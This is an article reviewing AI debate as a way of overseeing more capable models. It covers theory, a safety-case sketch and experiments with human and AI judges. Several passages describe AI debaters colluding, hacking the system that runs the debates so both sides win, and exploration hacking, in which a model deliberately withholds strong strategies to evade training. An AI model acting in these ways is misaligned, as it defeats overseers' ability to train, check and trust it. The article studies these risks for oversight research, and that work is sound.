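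In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-4's answers to questions on subjects such as surgery and contract law, then had them research the answers online. The research made participants more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. There was no debate, and an opponent might have corrected them, but the result shows that letting judges check for themselves isn't always enough.

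In a May 2025 post published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Irving models this problem by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. He proposes letting Bob select up to that fraction of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with answers of Bob's choice. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of questions.

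In the prime-counting debate, this would let Bob replace the judge's answer about one number. He could correct the mistake about 57 and defeat the false count of 19. But if Alice honestly said 18, he could declare that 59 isn't prime, and she could no longer prove an exact count. She might still be able to defend the claim that there are between 15 and 21 primes, because one or two wrong answers wouldn't move the count outside that range. As with stability, this protection makes precise claims harder to defend.

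Irving's post also points out that the answer depends on which questions μ covers. A judge might be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1 per cent. Developers can see which questions the debates end on, but would still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Measuring the judge's error rate requires correct answers to compare with, and many important questions have none. Dai also doubted that many useful arguments would still work after Bob's changes. If μ covers a very wide range of questions, the ones relevant to a particular debate may be such a small fraction that Bob can replace the judge's answers to all of them.

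The reply to the first point was that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. That would show how much protection is possible before progress stops, but not how often the judge is wrong. The expert teams are a more promising check, as long as they don't make the same mistakes as the judge.

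### When more judges help

In a February talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the institute, proposed juries as a partial remedy for debaters who steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Juries help when jurors tend to make different mistakes. If each of 11 jurors independently has a 30 per cent chance of getting a question wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 8 per cent of the time. But if each of them has a 60 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 75 per cent of the time.

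Debaters influence which question the jury ends up deciding, so they have a reason to look for one most people get wrong. On such a question, a larger jury does worse. A jury therefore needs members who make different mistakes, and its average accuracy on ordinary questions poorly predicts how it will do against skilled debaters. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in a 2026 paper that juries need to be reliable on the worst claims debaters can steer them to. As that paper predicted, the panels of identical AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested kept the majority's mistakes.

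### Will the debaters find the honest strategy?

Two debaters could defeat any judge if they worked together. The zero-sum reward discourages this, but Irving and colleagues describe a possible case in which one debater, Alice, tries to hack the system running the debates so that both sides win forever. Her opponent, Bob, could win the current debate by exposing the attempt, but he might gain more by letting it succeed.

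Debaters could also collude more subtly by both avoiding certain strong arguments. If one debater used such an argument, it would win and training would reinforce the behavior, but this can't happen if neither debater ever tries one. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

Debaters may fail to learn the truth even if they withhold nothing. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that proofs about debate usually assume the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, debaters must infer this from the verdicts, and success is measured by how many wrong answers they propose along the way. They constructed problems that competing debaters never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters can learn to solve them after a fixed number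 of mistakes. Cooperation here means working together to find the truth, which developers can't assume untrusted AI systems would do.

Wrong verdicts can also cause many times their own number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues found problems where the debaters can keep their mistakes to *d* or fewer if the judge is perfect, but where *k* wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only a little more than *k* mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, so typical training may go better, but having a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time doesn't guarantee that the model will be wrong only that often.

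### What else a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for a model trained by debate and used inside an AI company to do AI research. The model would work in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what might take people a week or two, and then send back a report. The company would then reset the data centre.

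Besides good human judgment, debate needs rules that prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this. Training must also bring the debaters close to the best strategies in the game as a whole, since a strategy that no small change improves may still be bad. Developers would therefore need evidence that the model isn't exploration hacking, and the institute didn't know how to get that reliably. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she hadn't been holding back.

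Training must also continue while the model is in use, because it might otherwise start behaving differently. The work has to be low-stakes, because the guarantee allows a small fraction of wrong answers, and in high-stakes work even one could be catastrophic. The institute excluded questions that involve value judgments and chose a subject on which it expected people to have less systematic bias. It didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

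The sketch adds a stricter check for the final report. The company runs several debates about the report and uses it only if it passes all of them. This would catch many errors that a judge misses by chance, but an error in the judge's blind spot could pass every time.

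## Do judges do better with two advocates than with one or none?

The proofs about debate apply to ideal debaters and a judge who makes few mistakes. Experiments with real people and models test whether judges are right more often after a debate than after hearing one adviser or nobody. The early results conflicted, mostly, it seems, because of differences in how much the judges could find out for themselves and in what the researchers compared debate with.

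### Short debates that didn't help

Several of the early studies with human judges used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read a story and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, using up to 500 characters plus up to three quotations. Writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge to choose a wrong answer as for persuading one to choose the right answer.

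The 194 judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always see the story. Some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had wrong answers that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with quotations and 71.7 per cent with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. So the quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had distrusted the arguments and stopped using them.

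The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so they weren't really debating. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version in which professional writers added a rebuttal to each argument and judges had up to five minutes. Judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. Those who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. Both groups abstained the rest of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments as without.

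### Hiding the story from the judge

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges read only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted from the story, which averaged 3.5 per cent of its text. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Most of the participants were on New York University's debate team.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap that large would appear about one time in 25. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate can quote. When judges of debates were wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had overlooked important evidence.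 In a quarter of those mistakes, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before either side could reply.

The judges also stated how confident they were, and their score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

A judge who said 50 per cent and stopped at once would score −1, while one who was 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Consultancy judges were right three times out of four, but they would have scored better on average by saying 50 per cent and stopping at once. They used more rounds than debate judges and tended to be overconfident.

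When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at deception, fooling judges only 13 per cent of the time as a consultant for the wrong answer. When it argued for the right answer, judges rejected that answer 26 per cent of the time. It also debated poorly, often repeating quotations and seldom answering its opponent's points.

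A few months later, AI debaters did help judges do better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo debaters on the same kind of question, again with the story hidden from the judges. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. A program marked each quotation that matched the text, so debaters couldn't pass off invented ones as genuine.

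| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5 per cent of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. When the researchers kept only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75 per cent confident, 65 per cent of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94 per cent. A supervisor could therefore use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need a closer look.

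### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters become better at winning. They ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters, which differed in the underlying model and in how many drafts they chose from, and rated each one by how often it won. Higher-rated debaters gained more from being assigned the right answer. When two copies of the same debater debated, the AI judge was more accurate if that debater had a high rating.

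In consultancy, by contrast, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. The researchers suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for true answers, so choosing among drafts mostly improved their arguments for false ones. The results with human and GPT-4 debaters fit the same pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debates from 78 to 84 per cent and lowered it in consultancies from 80 to 74 per cent, though neither change was statistically significant.

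This is encouraging, because an oversight method should get better, or at least no worse, as models improve. But the debaters in the tournament had all been through training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers than a model trained to win. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also a much weaker form of optimisation than training.

### Why the results differed

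Unlike Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found a gain. They suggested this was because their judges couldn't see the story and could ask questions, and because their debates could go on longer.

Being able to ask questions probably doesn't explain why judges do better with two advocates than with one. Khan and colleagues had some judges question the debaters between rounds and others read a finished transcript, and both groups were equally accurate.

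Debate length doesn't seem to matter much either, at least with AI debaters. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change, and they note that extra rounds hadn't helped in Khan's experiments. Extra rounds may help more when the debaters are good at rebuttal, which GPT-4 was not. Michael and colleagues argue that an open-ended debate discourages lying because there might always be another reply, but nobody had tested this separately.

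That leaves the information gap. A debate can add much more when judges can't see the story, because they depend on the debaters for all their information about it. Judges who can see the story can look for the answer themselves, and a quotation shows them where to look.

If so, debate may have helped mainly by bringing out evidence. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan's tests, judges who saw only the quotations did better than those who also saw the arguments. Parrish and colleagues had found the same. Two opponents with access to a text will each quote whatever supports their side, which gives the judge the important passages from both. This is useful only if the quotations can be checked. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a check, the dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Finding the important passages is also a different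 problem from the one debate is meant to solve, in which the judge may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

### The same test without hidden information

Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks on which the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article about the question. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and general knowledge, and one included images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four AI models of varying strength.

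Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. The comparison with direct answering, in which the judge works alone, was much less clear:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
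| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The last column leaves out the questions with images, where debate made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to follow the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so its result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. That leaves two relevant judges, one with a small gain and one with no clear gain. Even on questions where the article was hidden during debates, every judge did better by reading the article than by reading a debate about it.

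Kenton and colleagues also looked at 12 logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The models may have had little practice at judging debates, since developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. The researchers suggest training judges on debates before concluding that debate doesn't help.

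### Why the comparison matters

A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is an easy opponent for debate to beat. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, *h* the judge's accuracy on those questions, and *d* the judge's accuracy on the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is

*rh* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

In the experiment with human debaters, *d* was 60 per cent and overall accuracy was 74 per cent, so with *r* at one half, *h* must have been about 88 per cent. If the same consultants had been right 85 per cent of the time and the judges had behaved in the same way, overall accuracy would have been 0.85 × 88 + 0.15 × 60, or about 84 per cent, the same as for debate. Debate's whole advantage would have disappeared without any change in how well judges could tell good arguments from bad ones.

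Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at consultants who argued for the answer they would have given anyway, which is closer to ordinary use. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judges, the consultant's answer was right 84 per cent of the time. The judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong.

They compared these consultancies with debates in which one side argued for the model's own answer and the other argued against it. In the debates, judges were much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Because 84 per cent of the answers were right, each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancelled out about five gained on wrong ones. Overall accuracy was therefore no higher in the debates, and it was lower when an article was hidden. Debate may still be better for training a model, because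 a judge who approves wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

Judges who do better with debate than with a single consultant might do just as well with double consultancy, in which two advocates argue for different answers without responding to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares all three, using debaters trained to win. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5 per cent of the time with debate, 82.2 per cent with double consultancy and 73.5 per cent with one consultant. On harder questions the figures were 65.7, 62.0 and 56.7 per cent. Most of the gain over one consultant came from hearing a case for each answer, though the exchange between debaters perhaps added a little on the harder questions.

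### A wider gap in ability

The models that most need oversight will be much more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how debate would fare as that gap grows. They had 13 models take turns as judges and debaters, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a judge rated *J* should beat debaters rated *D* with probability

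1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On three of the four question sets, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no harder to judge as debaters. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' general ability to make little difference, since a debate sets them against each other. They saw this as good news because it suggests that a judge could keep up with more persuasive models.

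They estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time at a gap of 400 points in general rating, where voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. A judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50 per cent of the time. The estimate allows for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, wherever that works better than a single step. Success rates in the study's other three games were lower, from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent, but they aren't directly comparable with the rate for debate because a player who guessed in those games would almost never win.

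The projection comes from straight lines fitted to the ratings, with only 20 questions in each set, so it is a rough warning rather than a measured accuracy. It suggests that debaters who are no harder to judge are little help if the judge can barely tell the two sides apart to begin with.

### When a critic helps

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported larger gains on tasks with no hidden information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model (the proposer) solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model (the critic) then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Neither setup requires a model to argue against its own assessment.

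The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For the solutions that are really correct, let TP be the number the judge accepts and FN the number the judge rejects, and let FP be the number of incorrect solutions the judge accepts. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The same formula gives an F1 for spotting incorrect solutions, with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 is 80 per cent accurate, with an F1 of 89 per cent for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 44 per cent. A judge who accepts 70 of the correct solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 incorrect ones is 82 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 73 per cent.

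They tested five pairs of models, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked the solution: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
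| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the large Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The gains on the three successful pairs therefore range from about 7 to 16 points. Much of the improvement came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved. The share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed.

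The researchers conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check instead of summarising it as testimony. On the three successful pairs, the judges came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they had gained nearly all they could from it. On the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less for themselves once they had a criticism to read.

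In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate still failed in two, so this advantage isn't enough. Many arguments for debate start from the idea that checking is easier than solving, but if checking is also easier for the judge, a critic may have nothing to add.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially one the researchers arrived at after seeing which pairs improved. The three pairs that improved met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough. The successful pairs also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain all of the improvement. The conditions are still useful because a developer can measure them on problems with known answers before relying on debate.

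Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference. On the successful pairs, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of a full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. This counts against the usual account of debate, in which the judge learns from seeing which claims hold up under attack. One independent check seems to have been enough, and it takes fewer rounds. Rebuttals could still be useful during training, when the prospect of a reply might discourage a critic from making false objections.

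### Letting the advisers agree

The exchange between debaters may add so little because it is the wrong kind of exchange. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with cooperative discussion. It used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative discussions, the models looked for the crux (the premise or step their disagreement depended on), and either could switch to the other's answer. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

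| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| The stronger adviser of each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Judges had an easier choice after a debate than when working alone, so it is misleading to compare their accuracy, which was more than twice as high after a debate. A judge working alone had to choose among all the options, while a judge with two advisers knew that one of two answers was likely to be right. Choosing between those two at random would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than debate did. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, accuracy after a debate was between 33 and 44 per cent for every combination of judge and advisers. The debates there seem to have made the wrong answer more convincing. Judges were more accurate on average when the advisers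 made separate statements instead of debating, so the adversarial exchange did some harm in this experiment.

Cooperation did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set. The judge contributed almost nothing to that result, because the advisers agreed at least 96 per cent of the time and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1 per cent therefore roughly measures how often the advisers settled on the right answer by themselves. A supervisor who ignored the discussion and always trusted the stronger adviser would have done slightly better. In another test with one pair of advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about three points with stronger judges, which could make more use of the arguments.

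Cooperation also assumes that the advisers honestly try to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues say that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest advisers, but cooperation seems riskier. A dishonest adviser only has to hold out until the other gives in, and the judge then sees two experts agreeing. Debate at least rewards the opponent for continuing to object.

### The studies side by side

The table leaves out the experiment with trained debaters and gives differences in accuracy unless marked otherwise. None of these studies measured how many judges a debate corrected and how many it misled, which would require asking each judge before and after the debate.

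| Study | Judge | Information gap | Baseline | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | People | Small: 90 seconds with the story | Story and quotations | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Small: up to five minutes | Story and quotations | −2.6 points, not significant |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Story hidden | Consultant, wrong half the time | +10 points with human debaters; −2 with GPT-4, not significant |
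| Khan and colleagues | People and AI | Story hidden | Consultant, wrong half the time | +10 points (people), +22 (AI) |
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI | Story hidden | Direct answering | +28 points (people), +28 (AI) |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI | Article hidden in three sets of nine | Direct answering | Gain for most judges with an article hidden; mixed otherwise |
| Engels and colleagues | AI | Varied by question set | Coin toss | +1.7 points, projected for a 400-point gap |
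| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | AI | None | Consultant defending its own answer | +7 to +16 points of macro-F1 on three pairs of five |
| Jiang and colleagues | AI | None | Double consultancy | −8 points |

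## Do judges who begin with the wrong answer move toward the right one?

In two experiments, researchers asked judges the same question before and after a debate. Unlike the questions in a typical public debate vote, these had known answers, so the researchers could count how many judges switched to the right answer and how many switched to the wrong one. In both experiments, judges who began with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than judges who began with the right one. Even so, most judges who began with the wrong answer kept it.

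### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as the subject because they wanted judges with strong opinions. From a survey of 650 people in the United States, they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed factual claims from a set of 121, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

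Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. The judge then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debaters and consultants could cite web sources, including misleading ones that the researchers had gathered for the false side. Judges could ask questions but couldn't read the sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

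| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

The last two columns follow from the published accuracies and the number of judges who changed their answers. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

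Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points compared with their own first answers. The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are the gaps between final accuracy after a debate and final accuracy after a consultancy. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point gap was small enough to be chance.

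Sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else. A person's general view of the pandemic evidently did little to predict whether they would get a particular claim right, and some true claims, like the one about cloth masks, fit a sceptic's views. To see whether wrong judges move towards the truth, it is more useful to sort people by their first answer than by their general view.

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of the judges who started out wrong, 45 per cent and 46 per cent respectively. Of the judges who started out right, debate misled 15 per cent and consultancy misled 31 per cent, so debate's whole advantage came from misleading fewer of those judges.

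The consultancy sessions suggest why. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who began with the right answer switched 51 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. A consultant arguing for the right answer is more persuasive than a debate, but one arguing for the wrong answer is often persuasive too, and the judge doesn't know which answer the consultant has been given.

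However, the debates and consultancies did not use comparable groups of judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised, which could explain some of the ten-point gap in final accuracy. This selection matters less for the rise from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, which compares the debate judges with themselves, but ordinary judges might have gained less.

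### Ten scientific topics

Carro and colleagues went the other way and chose subjects on which most people have only weak beliefs. Their ten topics were:

- supersonic aircraft
- 3D-printed organs
- controlled nuclear fusion
- quantum computers
- spacecraft for civilians
- mirror-image molecules
- embryo models made without sperm or egg
- exascale supercomputers
- pictures of black holes
- planets around other stars

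Each topic had a true general statement, a false one, and ten specific questions. On supersonic aircraft, for instance, the general question was whether humans have built them, and one specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest. People who held the right general belief usually chose the right specific answer. General beliefs and specific answers matched about 67 per cent of the time.

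Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each specific question, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The debater with the false answer had to argue as if the false general statement were true. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds. In the first round of one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other side argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist.

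The study had 507 participants, and each read one debate or questioned one consultant. Three of the five groups read a debate and then answered the same question again. One of these groups stopped there, and the other two then discussed the question with other people or with AI judges. The answers those two groups gave before their discussions can therefore serve as two further tests of debate.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
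|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 34% | 11% |
| Debate, later discussed with AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 35% | 26% |

The main result is the 16-point gain in the second row (*p* = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). Consultancy produced no gain. As with the COVID-19 claims, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting people who were wrong, but it was much less likely to move people who were right toward the wrong answer.

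Carro and colleagues don't report a test that directly compares debate with consultancy for human judges. They show that accuracy changed significantly in one group but not the other, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate, but with samples this small, that gap could easily be chance. The corruption rates differ far more clearly. Four of the 38 judges who started with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often random allocation would produce a split at least this uneven, gives *p* = 0.001. This comparison was chosen after the results were known, so it is less convincing than the *p*-value suggests, though the COVID-19 study partly offsets this weakness by showing the same pattern.

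Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar weakness in people who hear only one adviser. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and then answered again. Without feedback on who had been right, people were persuaded 48 per cent of the time by an assistant that had always been wrong, and 38 per cent of the time by one that had always been right. Arguing for the truth made the assistant more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

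### Could the gain be a drift towards chance?

The debate-only group started at 41.3 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Part of the gain could therefore be the drift towards chance that coin-tossing judges would produce. If a fraction *s* of the judges toss a coin for their second answer, the rest repeat their first, and *a* is the share who were right at the start, the expected share at the end is

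*a* + *s*(0.5 − *a*).

With *a* at 0.413, accuracy goes up whatever the value of *s*. If every judge tossed a coin, accuracy would rise by 8.7 points, more than half of the reported gain, even though no one had learned anything. The final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is above 50, but 92 people guessing at random would land at least that far from 50 in about one run out of six. The headline numbers alone are therefore not enough to rule out this explanation.

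Judges who started with the wrong answer switched more often than those who started with the right one. Of the 54 who started wrong, 19 switched (a correction rate of 35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started right (a corruption rate of 11%). If switching were unrelated to starting wrong, the two rates would be about equal, and a gap at least this large would occur less than once in a hundred tries (*p* = 0.008).

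Accuracy also rose in the other two debate groups, although neither rise was significant by itself. These groups started at 52.0 and 50.5 per cent, so random guessing would have changed their accuracy very little. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. After the debates, 58 judges had switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A drift to 50 per cent would account for only 1.5 points of the rise. The debate-only group's low starting accuracy evidently inflated its 16-point rise, so ten points is a better estimate of debate's effect on these judges.

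Rahman's judges provide a further check. They started at 63.2 per cent accuracy, which drift towards chance would have lowered, but their accuracy rose.

Guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation for one subgroup. Among the debate-only judges who held the wrong general belief, the share with the right specific answer rose from 20 to 44 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People with the wrong general belief did not end above 48 per cent in any group. The change among judges with the right general belief is more informative, because their share rose from 62 to 70 per cent, away from chance. Neither subgroup's change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

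Even on the better estimate, these judges would give a supervisor a noisy signal. About 41 per cent of their verdicts were wrong after the debate, and two-thirds of the people who began with the wrong answer still had it. When people changed their minds, the new answer was right 70 per cent of the time in the three debate groups and 63 per cent in the COVID-19 debates. After a consultancy, it was right 47 or 48 per cent of the time, so a change of mind there did not indicate which answer was right.

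The researchers wrote the true and false statements for the ten topics themselves and did not have experts check them, which weakens all the results on those topics. If a statement were labelled wrongly, corrections on it would be counted as corruptions. At least one general statement, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable because it depends on what counts as an organ.

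### Confidence and related questions

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the judge's stated confidence in an answer, as a probability, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which judges heard a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The consultancy judges would therefore have scored better by saying 50 per cent every time, as would the consultancy judges in the experiment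 with human debaters.

As in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, acting only on confident verdicts would have improved accuracy. In the human debate groups that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 hardly improved accuracy, and only 28 per cent of verdicts met it. The excluded verdicts would include many of the hard cases that most need supervision.

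People who began less sure gained about four points more from debate than the others, but the difference wasn't significant. In the COVID-19 study, the method affected who was misled more than initial confidence did. Among judges who started with the right answer and a confidence of 40 or less, debates misled 12 per cent and consultancies misled 41 per cent. Among the most confident, the figures were 13 and 27 per cent.

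Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one question helps people answer another. A separate group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic flights, a person might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This group answered correctly 58.4 per cent of the time, close to the 57.6 per cent for people who answered the question they had read about.

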